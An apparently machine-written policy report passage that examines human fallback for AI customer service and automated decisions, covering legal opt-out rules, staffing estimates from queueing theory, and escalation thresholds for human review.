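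Besides the opt-out, the White House budget office's 2024 memorandum told federal agencies to notify people whom their AI had harmed, and to maintain a fallback and escalation route to timely human consideration for them. The 2025 memorandum dropped the general opt-out and the separate duty to notify. It kept human review and appeal, and added that the appeal process shouldn't place an unnecessary burden on the person. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply these practices to their "high-impact" AI or stop using it, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers. Neither memorandum gives anyone a right to sue, and both bind only federal agencies, so they would not have covered Michigan's fraud software or Nevada's draft rulings.

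The table leaves out SB 947 and Colorado's replacement act.

| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Time limit | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1609 | Companies with over $500 million in revenue | Customer asks for a person | 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | $5,000, then $10,000 per violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |
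| California AB 578 | Food delivery platforms | Automated system can't address the concern | "Promptly" | None set in the act | In force |
| New York City rule | Most companies doing business in the city | Customer uses an automated service | Transfer in one step; no fixed wait | $525, rising to $3,500 | Proposed |
| Spain, Law 10/2025 | Large companies and basic services | Caller asks for a person | About three minutes | Usually €100,000 | Adaptation year ends in late December |
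| EU Directive 2023/2673 | Sellers of financial services online | Consumer asks for a person | None | Set by each country | Applies since June 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations using personal data | Solely automated decision with a significant effect | One month to answer a request | €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | In force; changes proposed |
| EU AI Act, oversight duties | Developers and users of high-risk AI | Use of a high-risk system | None | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | Postponed to December 2027 for most uses |
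| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Organisations using personal data | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | One month to answer a request | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher | In force |
| California automated decision rules | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Software replaces a human in a significant decision | 15 business days to act on an opt-out | About $2,700, or $8,000 if intentional | Compliance by 1 January 2027 |
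| US budget office memorandum, 2025 | Federal agencies | High-impact AI harms someone | "Timely" | None; agency must stop using the AI | In force |

### Where the protection runs out

The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many people. If the article had applied to Michigan when it ran its fraud software, people accused by the software alone would have had a claim under it. People whose cases the software passed to an investigator might not have, although the agency later reversed many of those findings too. The SCHUFA judgment would help some of them, but they would have to show that the investigators had relied heavily on the software.

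Asking whether the human involvement was "meaningful" is a better test, but it moves the argument to what the human did. If software alone had stopped the Belfast mother's Child Benefit, she could now demand human intervention under the UK's data protection rules. If an official had approved the suspension, HMRC could reply that a person had already decided. She would then have to show that the official hadn't really considered her case, and the evidence for that would be in HMRC's files. California's three conditions would give her something more definite to argue about, because she could ask what the official had looked at besides the match. A regulator could learn more from how long officials spend on each case and how often they reject the software's suggestion, and could demand these figures without waiting for a complaint.

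The exceptions that let an organisation offer an appeal instead of an opt-out are reasonable when the person learns of the decision promptly and can wait without serious harm. They are not reasonable for someone like the Michigan claimant who discovered the accusation when the state took her tax refund. No rule in the table automatically suspends a decision during an appeal, although Australia's Royal Commission recommended this for disputed debts.

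The two duties also don't always lead a customer to the same person. Suppose a large letting company's software rejects a tenant in California in 2027. If she counts as a customer under AB 1609, she could ask for a person and might be speaking to one within 15 minutes, but that agent doesn't need any authority over the rejection. Her right to have it reconsidered comes from the privacy rules, so she would have to use the company's appeal process under those rules. If a law required the first person she reached to accept the appeal and pass it to someone who could decide it, she wouldn't need to know that these are different rights.

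## What does a human fallback cost in staff and waiting time?

Customers can reach a person quickly only if someone is free to answer, so a service pays for its human fallback even when nobody is using it. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple way to estimate how many people a service must keep on duty and how much that number falls when an AI answers first.

### Offered load and the square-root rule

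The offered load, R, is the average number of staff that incoming work keeps busy. It equals arrivals per hour times hours per case. If a call centre receives 600 contacts an hour and each takes an adviser six minutes (0.1 hours), R is 60.

Sixty advisers would not be enough. Contacts arrive at random, so one minute may bring five and the next fifteen, and an adviser who sits idle in the quiet minute can't save that time for the busy one. With exactly 60 on duty, the queue would tend to grow all day. The centre needs a margin, and the square-root staffing rule sets its size:

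N = R + β√R

N is the number of staff on duty, and managers choose β according to how much waiting they will accept. The square root appears because, if every contact got an immediate answer, the number in progress would average R and typically differ from that average by about √R. With β = 1, the centre needs 60 + 7.7, or about 68 people.

According to van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, the share of callers who have to wait at all in a large centre comes close to

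1 / (1 + βΦ(β)/φ(β))

where φ(β) is the height of the standard bell curve at β, and Φ(β) is the area under the curve to the left of that point. With β = 1, about 22% of callers wait. With β = 0.5 about half do, and with β = 2 only 3% do, but the centre then needs about 76 people.

The average wait is the share of callers who wait, times the length of a contact, divided by the average number of free advisers (N − R), so waits rise steeply as staff near full use. With 68 advisers, who are busy 88% of the time, the average wait is about ten seconds. It is 46 seconds with 64 advisers, a little over two minutes with 62, and five minutes with 61, who are busy 98% of the time. On an ordinary day, a large centre therefore needs few extra advisers to meet a generous limit on waiting. Sixty-two advisers would answer all but about one caller in 200 within the 15 minutes that California's AB 1609 allows.

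### When an AI answers first

Now suppose an AI takes every contact first and resolves 70% of them, leaving 180 an hour for the staff. Wang and colleagues report that in Alibaba's experiment, chats the AI escalated for technical reasons lasted 19% longer than similar chats handled by a person throughout. If the same increase applies here, each escalated contact takes 7.14 minutes instead of six. The offered load falls to 21.4, and the centre needs about 26 people.

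Staff numbers fall slightly less than the workload (62% against 64%) because a small team needs proportionally more spare capacity, which rises from 13% of the load with 68 advisers to 21% with 26. In a smaller team, one adviser's quiet spell is less likely to coincide with another's rush. Even so, the average wait rises from ten seconds to about 24.

Some customers will want a person from the start. If a fifth of the 420 whose problems the AI could have resolved opt out at once, they add 84 six-minute contacts, which raises the load to 29.8 and the staff needed to about 35. That is nine more people than before, but still only about half of the original 68. The centre can't offer the choice without hiring them, because its 26 advisers have room for at most 45 extra contacts an hour. If more than about one in nine of those 420 customers chose a human, the queue would never clear.

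A breakdown takes more staff time and causes longer waits. If the AI fails for an hour, the 26 advisers can handle 260 of the 600 contacts, even if they work without a pause. The other 340 represent 34 hours of work. When the AI comes back, new escalations take up most of the staff's time, leaving the equivalent of 4.6 advisers, who need over seven hours to clear the backlog. The centre could instead send those 340 people back to the AI, which would resolve 238 of the contacts and cut the recovery to under three hours. But those people would have to start again with a machine after a long wait for a person. Some would have given up by then, which shortens the queue but leaves them without help.

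### What the example assumes

These figures count people on duty at one moment, so a service would have to employ more people to cover breaks, leave and other shifts. They assume that contacts arrive at a steady average rate, that every adviser can handle every contact, and that nobody hangs up. The steady rate is the easiest assumption to relax, and Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006) show how to adapt the standard methods when demand varies predictably over the day.

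Unpredicted demand is a bigger problem. *Capacity Sizing Under Parameter Uncertainty* finds that the square-root rule stops being valid once uncertainty about the arrival rate outweighs ordinary random variation. An AI adds this kind of uncertainty because staff receive only the contacts it fails to resolve. If its success rate slipped from 70% to 60%, perhaps because it mishandled questions about a new tariff, staff would get 240 contacts an hour instead of 180. The load would rise by a third to 28.6, which 26 people can't carry. They would fall steadily behind at any success rate below about 64%.

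The 19% could be too high or too low. It covers the whole chat, including the part the AI handled, so an adviser may spend less time on an escalated contact than the example assumes. But chats that the AI escalated because the customer was upset took 41% longer than comparable chats handled by humans. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation (2026)* says that a doctor's speed depends on whether they quickly confirm the AI's suggestion or make an independent diagnosis. A manager who plans for quick confirmations is therefore also deciding, perhaps without noticing, how much checking doctors will do.

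The riskiest assumption is that every contact takes a person six minutes, because an AI mostly resolves the easy ones. If the remaining 180 contacts would have taken ten minutes each even without the AI, and escalation adds 19% to that time, the centre needs 42 people instead of 26.

| Situation | Contacts reaching staff per hour | Offered load | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff answer everything | 600 | 60.0 | 68 |
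| AI resolves 70% | 180 | 21.4 | 26 |
| AI resolves 70%; a fifth of the rest of its customers opt out | 264 | 29.8 | 35 |
| AI resolves 70%; half of them opt out | 390 | 42.4 | 49 |
| AI resolves 70%, but only the easy contacts | 180 | 35.7 | 42 |
| AI resolves 35% | 390 | 46.4 | 53 |

In the opt-out rows, the people who opt out are those whose problems the AI would have resolved. The last row uses the share of chats that Alibaba's AI finished without escalation in August 2024. Today's systems are much better, but a company that is promised a system that finishes 70% of chats without escalation and gets one that finishes 35% will need twice the staff it planned for.

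### When answering with AI saves labour

Let h be the cost of having a person handle a contact from the start, b the AI's cost per contact, and h′ the cost of a person's time after an escalation. The company pays b every time the AI tries, including when it fails, and h′ for the share of contacts that escalate, e. Putting the AI first is cheaper if

b + e × h′ < h, or e < (h − b) / h′

In the example, an AI that needs no staff time of its own saves labour as long as fewer than 84% of contacts escalate (6 / 7.14). The example's escalation rate is 30%, well below that limit. The limit drops to 70% if staff spend a minute supervising each AI conversation, to 50% if the escalated contacts are the ten-minute ones, and to 42% if both are true.

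Opt-outs don't change the limit, because the company pays h for those customers with or without the AI. They only reduce the number of contacts on which it can save. Customers who come back do matter, because a case that the AI marks as resolved still counts towards e if the customer phones a person the next day. If a tenth of the 420 did this, e would rise from 30% to 37%, which alone would overwhelm the 26 advisers.

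A company can also lower e by hiding the phone number. In the formula, a customer who gives up counts the same as one whose problem the AI solved, so a manager who looks only at the escalation rate can't tell them apart.

### The customer's time

The company's accounts also leave out the time its customers spend. When staff answer everything, the average customer in the example spends 6.2 minutes, including the wait. Suppose all 600 customers instead start with a three-minute conversation with the AI, and the 180 whose problems it can't solve then wait 24 seconds and talk to an adviser for 7.14 minutes. The average falls to 5.3 minutes, but those 180 customers spend 10.5 minutes instead of 6.2.

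If the AI took four minutes instead of three, the average would rise to 6.3 minutes and customers as a whole would lose time. The company would still need 42 fewer advisers, so its staffing figures would not show that loss.

The comparison favours the AI much more when the wait for a human is long. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent customer service experience. Nearly four in five chatbot users had got through in under a minute, compared with a quarter to a third of those who used a live agent. But the chatbots resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while the agents resolved 79% to 87%. A chatbot built today would do better, but customers still can't know beforehand whether it can solve their problem.

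The same researchers ran experiments in which participants chose between two queues and then went through the one they chose. In one, they had to wait but were sure to get help. In the other, the first server was available at once but might fail, and then they had to wait for a second. Participants chose the second queue less often than they would have if they had only wanted to finish sooner, even when nobody mentioned a chatbot. This was partly because they disliked not knowing how long it would take and partly because they disliked being passed on. When the waits were long, learning that the first server was a bot put them off further. Even an accurate count of minutes therefore probably understates the burden of a failed AI conversation on the customer.

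### AI alone, staff alone or both

Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2025), in *Customer Service Operations*, model a company that chooses how many front-line advisers to employ, how capable a chatbot to train, and how long an adviser should keep trying before passing a customer to a more expensive expert. Customers know roughly how well each route works and pick one, or go elsewhere. The chatbot and the advisers both act as gatekeepers, solving what they can and sending the rest on.

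The researchers worked out the most profitable design for twelve combinations of wages and chatbot training costs. A chatbot without advisers was best in three, when training was cheap and wages were not low, or when wages were high and training costs rose slowly. Advisers without a chatbot were best in one, with low wages and expensive training. Using both was best in the other eight.

The model assumes that an expert takes every customer the chatbot fails, even when there are no advisers. It therefore can't be used to work out whether a company would profit from leaving those customers with no human help, as the worst services do.

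In one combination, a chatbot improves the quality of human help. Without the chatbot, the company does best with three advisers who make one quick attempt, which works 70% of the time, and then pass the customer on. This is poor service, but it frees the advisers for the next caller. A chatbot that resolves about 30% of its requests reduces the pressure on advisers, and the best design then has only two, who keep each customer until they have solved the problem. Profit per period rises from 1.70 to 2.82, and the better service also attracts more customers.

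But the company has little reason to choose the better service. With the same chatbot, one adviser who always passes difficult customers on would earn it 2.76, about 2% less. The parameters are illustrative, and a small change in them could change which option earns more. A rule or a reputation that rewards good service even slightly might be enough to decide the company's choice.

In an online survey by Dada and colleagues, people strongly disliked "cold" transfers, in which the next person is told nothing about their problem. They preferred "warm" transfers, in which the first agent passes on the details, even when this meant a longer wait. A warm transfer between two people takes more staff time because it occupies both at once, and the chatbot in the model can't make one at all. Software has since largely removed that limitation. PYMNTS describes a system from Genesys, a call-centre software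 company, that can verify a caller and pass the full history to a person. If such a record saved advisers one minute on each escalated contact, the centre in the example would need 23 people instead of 26.

### How many people want a human

The best evidence of demand for human help comes from what people do when they have the choice. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, runs a national phone line on which callers can use automated services or ask for an employee. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, covers the year to September 2025. Automation handled about 35 million calls that year, and employees handled roughly 33 million. Another 25 million calls ended without any service, mostly, it seems, while callers were trying to reach an employee. Counting those, about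 six calls in ten were attempts to reach a person, although many were probably repeat calls from the same people.

That makes the example's opt-out rate of a fifth look low for a benefits office, where questions concern someone's income and often depend on the details of one case. A parcel company would probably have fewer opt-outs. The chatbot on the SSA line answered 74 common questions, so more callers might also stay with a more capable AI.

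SSA callers were also willing to wait a long time, because they can't get their pension payments anywhere else. Those who hung up while on hold, didn't answer a callback or never received one had waited an average of 22 minutes in September 2025 and 38 minutes in March.

Surveys suggest less patience, but they are weaker evidence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1609 quotes a company's own survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI immediately. Of that group, 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait 11 minutes or more, so under a quarter of all respondents would wait more than five minutes. The company may have had a commercial interest in the results, and respondents were answering a hypothetical question. The committee also cites a poll in which 70% of Americans found automated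 phone systems frustrating, but people still use systems that frustrate them.

The SSA's published average wait can mislead. The agency's main measure, average speed of answer, was 30 minutes in January 2025. That month, callers who stayed on hold and got through waited an hour and 40 minutes on average, and those who accepted a callback waited two and a half hours. The published average was so much lower because the agency counted every accepted callback as a wait of zero. Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) explains that the agency stopped publishing callback waits that summer and relied more on the lower average. The auditors found that the figure was accurate by its own definition.

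Service has since improved. Social Security Administration figures for the fiscal year to April 2026 show an average speed of answer of 8.4 minutes, down from 20.3 a year earlier, and 75% of calls answered, up from 48%. The share of calls answered is the more useful measure, because callbacks can't inflate it in the same way that they can make the average speed of answer look better.

### Cheaper ways to keep a person available

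Callbacks move work to quieter hours without reducing it. They also let people get on with their day, which is probably why 23.8 million SSA callers accepted one, while 9.3 million stayed on the line until an employee answered. But callbacks make it easy to lose callers. The agency told callers how long they would be on hold but not when it would call back, and it cancelled any callback that staff hadn't made by the end of the day. Promising callers a time, and putting those it missed at the front of the next morning's queue, would take very little.

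Teams can also share staff. With separate queues, an adviser in one office may be idle while customers wait in another. Three centres like the one in the example would need 78 people if they worked separately and about 72 if they worked together. The gain is larger for small services. Ten local offices with an offered load of two each need about 34 people if they work separately, but about 24 if they answer one another's calls. This works only if advisers can open and change other offices' files, since otherwise every shared call ends in a transfer.

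Reserve staff are the best protection against surges and breakdowns. The SSA's phone staff fell from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 between October 2024 and June 2025. In July it began assigning about 1,000 field office employees a day to the national line, and the average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 to 7.5 minutes. Other changes may have contributed, and the auditors didn't check how the reassignments affected field offices. The agency later reported that average waits in field offices fell from 23.4 to 20.8 minutes over the following year, although fewer people visited. In the call centre example, an AI failure would require about 42 extra people within minutes, so the reserve would have to be staff who were already at work and knew the job.

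The AI can act as a reserve when staff are busy if the company can pay for more effort from it. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) models a service that spends more on each AI attempt when the human queue is long and less when it is short, while it learns which kinds of request the AI handles well. In simulations, this beat simpler policies. It can't make up for cutting too many staff, because those who remain still need enough time for the cases the AI fails even with maximum effort. It also doesn't help when the AI breaks down.

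Companies can also make choosing the AI less risky for customers. Kagan and colleagues found that more people chose the chatbot when they saw average waiting times, and that being honest about what it could handle helped when waits were short. They also recommend moving customers whom the chatbot has failed ahead of others in the queue for a person. They estimate that such measures could cut staffing costs by up to 19.7% in moderately busy services, though this figure comes from a model fitted to their experiments, not from a working call centre. Giving these customers priority is fair because they have already spent time with the AI, but it lengthens the wait for anyone who chose a person from the start, so heavy use of it would penalise that choice.

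The last option is to allow immediate opt-outs only on high-stakes matters, such as stopped benefits or a blocked bank account. Suppose these make up a quarter of the 420 contacts that the AI could resolve. If a fifth of those customers opt out, the centre needs 28 people, and if half do, it needs 32. If all customers can opt out and a fifth do, it needs 35. The restriction therefore saves between three and seven advisers, in a centre that has already cut 42. But someone has to decide in advance which problems are serious, and a customer whose serious problem is listed as trivial has to go through the AI first. Unless far more than a fifth of customers opt out, the saving is too small to justify these drawbacks.

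## When is a human check worth the delay?

A call centre with 26 advisers backing up its AI also has to decide which cases they should see. Some cases reach them because the customer asks for a person or the AI can't produce an answer. In many others, the AI produces an answer that may be wrong, and the company can either accept it or make the customer wait while someone checks it.

### The escalation threshold

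A check is worth making if it prevents more loss than it causes. The loss it prevents, on average, is the chance that the machine is wrong (p), times the loss from an error (L), times the share of errors that reviewers catch (c). Against this, the company has to set the cost of the review (r) and of the delay it imposes on other people in the queue (d). A case should therefore go to a person when

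p × L × c > r + d, or p > (r + d) / (L × c)

The right-hand side of the second version is the escalation threshold, the estimated risk of error above which a case goes to a human.

Suppose a review costs $4 and an error costs $200. If reviewers catch every error and nobody else is waiting, a review is worthwhile when the risk of error is above 4/200, or 2%. On a busy day, each review also delays the people behind it. If that delay costs them $6 in total, the threshold rises to 10/200, or 5%. If reviewers also catch only 60% of errors, it rises to 10/120, or 8.3%. The company should then let through a case with a 6% risk of error, though it should review the same case on a quiet day.

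Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, trace this kind of comparison to Chow's rule, under which a classifier declines to decide when its confidence is too low. Their version lets two kinds of error have different costs. They apply it to software that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. In their illustrative figures, a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as an expert review, and a false alarm costs three times as much. If reviewers are perfect, a forecast of "safe" needs a check when its risk of being wrong is above 1%, and a forecast of "harmful" needs one only when that risk is above 33%.

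Suppose a human check costs a benefits office $10, including the delay. If wrongly stopping a family's payments does $1,000 of harm and wrongly continuing them costs $100, the office should check decisions to stop payments when the risk of error is above 1%, and decisions to continue them only when it is above 10%.

The formula overstates the benefit of review because reviewers sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one. If they catch 60% of errors but spoil 2% of correct answers, the busy-day threshold rises from 8.3% to 11.3%. Yu and colleagues show that handing over a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine on those cases. In their river test, a reviewer would have had to be right about 93% of the time to break even, because the threshold was as low as 1% and most of the forecasts sent to review were already right.

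Few services know how often their reviewers help. For testing software that reads invoices and bank statements, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that services record four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts one, needlessly changes a correct answer, or passes on a case that remains unclear. The first three would supply the figures needed for the threshold.

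The machine's error rate is also hard to measure when it is low. If staff check 150 cases and find no errors, the true rate could still be 2%. Yu and colleagues built a risk estimator from six kinds of warning sign, and it ranked likely errors slightly better than the software's own confidence did. But it had to estimate risks of around 1% from about 1,200 past cases, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% under Chow's rule. Its total cost per day was also higher, at 0.57 of a review compared with 0.42.

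### The price of a busy queue

The $6 cost of delay changes from hour to hour. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a service in which cases arrive at random, each with a risk score, and software either decides a case or queues it for a fixed team of experts. The software also has good and bad periods. In a bad period, perhaps because fraudsters have changed their methods, it makes more errors on cases with the same score.

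The best policy in this model escalates a case when the expected cost of an automated error exceeds the review fee plus a "shadow price" of staff time, which is the extra cost, now and later, of making the queue one case longer. The shadow price rises with the queue, so the chance of error needed to justify a review rises too. If the shadow price were $1 with nobody waiting, $6 with ten people waiting and $16 with thirty, the thresholds in the example would be 2.5%, 5% and 10%, assuming that reviewers catch every error. A company that kept to 2.5% all day would add low-risk cases to a queue full of people with more serious problems.

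When the machine becomes less reliable, the cut-off score for a human check should normally fall. Suppose a score of 5% now means a true risk of 10%. If a check is still worthwhile at a true risk of 5%, staff should see every case with a score above 2.5%. But more cases now qualify, so the queue grows and the shadow price of staff time rises. If that price rose from $6 to $16, the threshold for true risk would be 10%, and the cut-off score would be back at 5%. Wang and Rachev can prove that the cut-off falls only by assuming that the added risk outweighs the added congestion. They think this is typical in fraud and health care, for example, where an error can do far more harm than a delay.

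A second model, from Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) in *Queue & AI*, shows what happens when the assumption fails. Reviewers glance at every AI draft and check it properly only if its risk exceeds a threshold. As in the first model, with a slight difference, this threshold is the loss from congestion divided by the product of the loss from an error and the effectiveness of review. In a numerical example where risky drafts become more common, the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%, because careful checking fills the queue and increases the loss from each minute of review. Reviewers therefore let through some drafts they would previously have checked. Whether a real service would tighten or loosen its checks when risky drafts become more common depends largely on how much spare staff time it has.

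Skipping a check may also create work later. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, checking the draft takes half an hour, but 15% of tasks come back with an error that takes about 2.3 more hours to fix. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. However, the few long repairs delay everyone behind them, so the average wait rises unless staff working by hand would have been busy more than 76% of the time. The $200 in the threshold formula should therefore include the staff time needed to fix an error.

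Wang and Rachev also identify a point past which no threshold works. Suppose a service decides that a person must see every case above a certain risk, which sends its staff 20 cases an hour in good spells and 40 in bad ones. The staff can handle 25. If bad spells take up a tenth of the time, the average is 22 an hour, and staff can clear the backlog from each bad spell afterwards. If bad spells take up a third of the time, the average is 26.7, and the service must either break its safety rule or let the queue grow without limit. It can avoid both only by hiring staff, accepting fewer cases or getting better software.

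These results are theoretical, and the proofs assume that reviewers never make mistakes and that the operator always knows how reliable the software currently is. The paper's only test is a simulation of content moderation with invented costs. The paper gives the capacity of five reviewers as 7.5 cases a minute, although its own figures work out to six. The best policy cost less than half as much as a fixed threshold, but the queue under the fixed threshold averaged only 0.22 of a case, so that policy hardly used its reviewers. The fairer comparison is with a policy that responded to the queue but not to the software's reliability. The best policy cost only 3.5% less than that one, but it reduced severe errors from 4.7% to 2.5%.

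### An experiment with human reviewers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested which cases to automate in an online experiment with American adults. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance to win $20. An AI fact-checker using GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates against known answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements scored at 70% were true.

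In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's score. They were right 73.5% of the time. Following the AI every time would have given 73.3%, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI put the chance at 50%, it could do no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62% of the time. When its score was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it.

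The researchers used these results to work out the best policy, which lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and sends the uncertain ones, with scores between 33% and 69%, to people who can see its score. They then tested this policy and four others on new participants, who judged eight statements under each.

| Who decides | Do people see the AI's score? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, people if not | Yes | 74.9% |
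| AI if confident, people if not | No | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | Yes, in full | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | Only as one of three levels | 72.5% |
| People decide everything | No | 68.9% |

Dividing the work improved results by 1.6 percentage points over letting the AI decide everything. Showing people the score on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This is not surprising, since a score near 50% gives a reviewer very little information. The score was much more useful when people had to decide every case. The Swedish mammography trial also focused human attention on the cases that software scored as high-risk, but a radiologist still read every scan.

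The policy is based only on the number of correct answers and leaves out the cost of people's time. With GPT-4o, it sends people about 455 of every 1,000 statements and yields about 23 more correct answers than the AI alone, or one for every 20 checks. At $10 a check, each extra correct answer would cost about $200, the full value of avoiding the error in the earlier example. A company with those costs should send people only the statements on which they are more accurate than the AI by at least five percentage points, which would still include the ones near 50%.

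Better AI further reduces the share of statements worth sending to people. The researchers estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, by combining its scores with people's accuracy in the first stage. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements instead of 45.5%, and would beat full automation by 0.4 points instead of 2.3, or one extra correct answer for about 35 checks. The real gain may be smaller, because the database's own answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors the researchers examined.

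This is good evidence against having people check everything, at least when the facts are public and the AI can look them up. The participants were amateurs with no private knowledge of the statements, but a benefits claimant usually knows something about her case that isn't public.

### Before, after or by sample

A person can check decisions before or after they take effect, and can check all the doubtful ones or a random sample. In SNAP, the US food benefits program, some states have an experienced reviewer check certain cases before any money goes out. After payment, every state must also draw a random sample of households each month, re-examine their files and interview them again. From October 2027, states that get 6% or more of benefit spending wrong are due to pay part of the benefit costs, which gives them a strong reason to add checks before payment.

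Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how states might choose which SNAP cases to review. A statistical model can rank households by risk, but the reviewer still has to search the file for an error that may not exist. An AI that read the documents could point to a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip. The simulation assumes that the AI would flag 80% of the errors that leave a trace in the documents, and that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time. An ordinary check of one part of a file takes ten minutes and has a 50% chance of finding an error if there is one. Where both methods brought a state's payment error rate below 6%, using risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time as using risk scores and flags together. The assumptions about the AI are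 guesses, but the combination still took less staff time in most states when Chohlas-Wood varied them.

The simulation doesn't measure how long applicants wait, and Chohlas-Wood warns that checks before payment may slow approvals or lead to more requests for documents. The effect of the delay depends on the decision. A family applying for food benefits goes without them while someone checks the file. If the office wants to stop a benefit, the family keeps its money during the check, and the state pays for any delay. HMRC did the opposite when it suspended Child Benefit before making inquiries.

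A check afterwards delays nobody, and staff can do it in a quiet hour, but it recovers only the part of the loss that is still reversible. If a case has a 6% risk of a $200 error and reviewers catch every error, a check beforehand on the busy day saves $12 on average and costs $10. A later check costs $4. If it can undo three-quarters of the harm, it saves $9 on average and is the better choice, with a net gain of $5 rather than $2. If it can undo only a quarter, it saves $3 and isn't worth making.

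| Decision | Example | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to undo, can wait | Dismissing a worker | Before it takes effect |
| Hard to undo, can't wait | Emergency treatment | At once, by someone already on duty |
| Easy to undo, can't wait | Blocking a suspicious card payment | Soon afterwards |
| Easy to undo, can wait | A library fine | By sample, and when someone complains |

Emergency treatment is the expensive one, because the service has to pay someone to be there whether or not a doubtful case arrives.

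A random sample mainly serves to measure how often the machine is wrong, and the operator can't set a threshold without it. It does almost nothing for the people whose cases it misses. The sample has to include cases the machine was confident about, because staff who see only what the software escalates will never learn how many errors pass below the threshold. Reviewers also need information from outside the file. SNAP interviews matter because they can reveal unreported household income, which an AI that reads only the documents would have no sign of.

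### Errors that only the affected person can see

The case of the mother in Belfast would probably fall below any threshold for a human check. Her record shows only a one-way flight, so the software has no basis for flagging the match as doubtful, and an official with the same file couldn't catch the error. In the formula, c is therefore close to zero, and no check would be quick enough to be worth making.

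Software can detect some of the cases it wasn't trained to handle. Yu and colleagues added a rule that sends a case to a person if it looks unlike the training data. When they tried their system on ten other river stations, the rule flagged every day's data for human review. Having experts check everything was then the cheapest policy at eight of the ten stations, but only if the experts made no mistakes and were unlimited in number. A one-way flight looks ordinary, so this rule would miss the mother's case too.

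A call from the person affected by a decision suggests that an error is more likely than the file indicates, and it gives the official something to check. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, makes a similar argument about courts. Litigants often know when a court has decided their case wrongly. Letting them appeal uses that knowledge, and it is cheap because the higher court hears only some of the cases. This can be a better use of money than improving every trial, and it explains why litigants, rather than the higher court, decide which cases to reopen.

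The same reasoning supports an opt-out on efficiency grounds, if people know enough about the process to see a mistake coming. Suppose the software is confident about 1,000 cases and wrong in ten of them. That 1% risk is below the busy day's 5% threshold, so none of the cases would go to a human. Now suppose that 60% of the people facing a wrong result ask for a human, and 5% of the others do. That makes about 56 requests, six of them about wrong results. The risk of error among those who ask is about 11%, well above the threshold. At $10 each, the checks cost about $560, and they save $1,200 if staff catch all six errors. Checking all 1,000 cases would cost $10,000 to save $2,000.

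A request for a person is less informative if many people make it for other reasons. If 20% of the unaffected customers ask for a person because they dislike chatbots, the risk among those who ask is only about 3%. That risk justifies a check on the quiet day but not on the busy one. An appeal is usually more informative than an opt-out because the person has already seen the result. On a busy day, many opt-outs may still not be worth the delay, and the case for honouring them then rests on fairness and on the needs of people who can't use the software.

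A request for a human check should get the claimant a check but shouldn't count in their favour. Edward Schwartz criticised Shavell's model because its appeal judges look only at what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone has appealed. Shavell (1996) defended that assumption in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*. The assumption suits a benefits office well, because if officials treated every request as a sign that the claimant was right, people with weak claims would ask too, and the requests would soon carry no information.

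The possibility of complaint can also improve decisions that nobody complains about. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal makes adjudicators decide better, at little cost if they avoid the decisions that people would appeal. This works only if losing an appeal has serious enough consequences for the operator, which it apparently didn't in Robodebt.

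Many people never find out that anything is wrong. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used AI models to examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They judged that 63% had failed, and that in 79% of those the user gave no clear sign of a problem. Some users had accepted a wrong answer that the chatbot stated with complete confidence. The 79% overstates how often people are fooled, because most of the conversations contained only one user message, and a user could notice the error and leave without saying so. Among longer conversations the share was 50%. When the researchers put 2,000 of the old questions to newer models, the models failed far less often, but most of the failures were still invisible. These were single questions, though, so users had no chance to object.

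A claimant notices when her payments stop, but someone may not apply for a benefit if a chatbot wrongly tells her that she doesn't qualify. Being able to opt out of the chatbot does little for her, and she has no formal decision to appeal. The operator can find errors like this only by sampling the answers that seemed to go well.

A company may also set the threshold too high because it counts only its own losses. If an error costs $200 but the customer bears $160 of that, the company loses only $40, and its threshold on the busy day is 25% instead of 5%. It would then skip the check on a case with a 20% chance of being wrong. A customer who can insist on a human check can still get one if she knows she needs it.

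## Does a person who takes over put things right?

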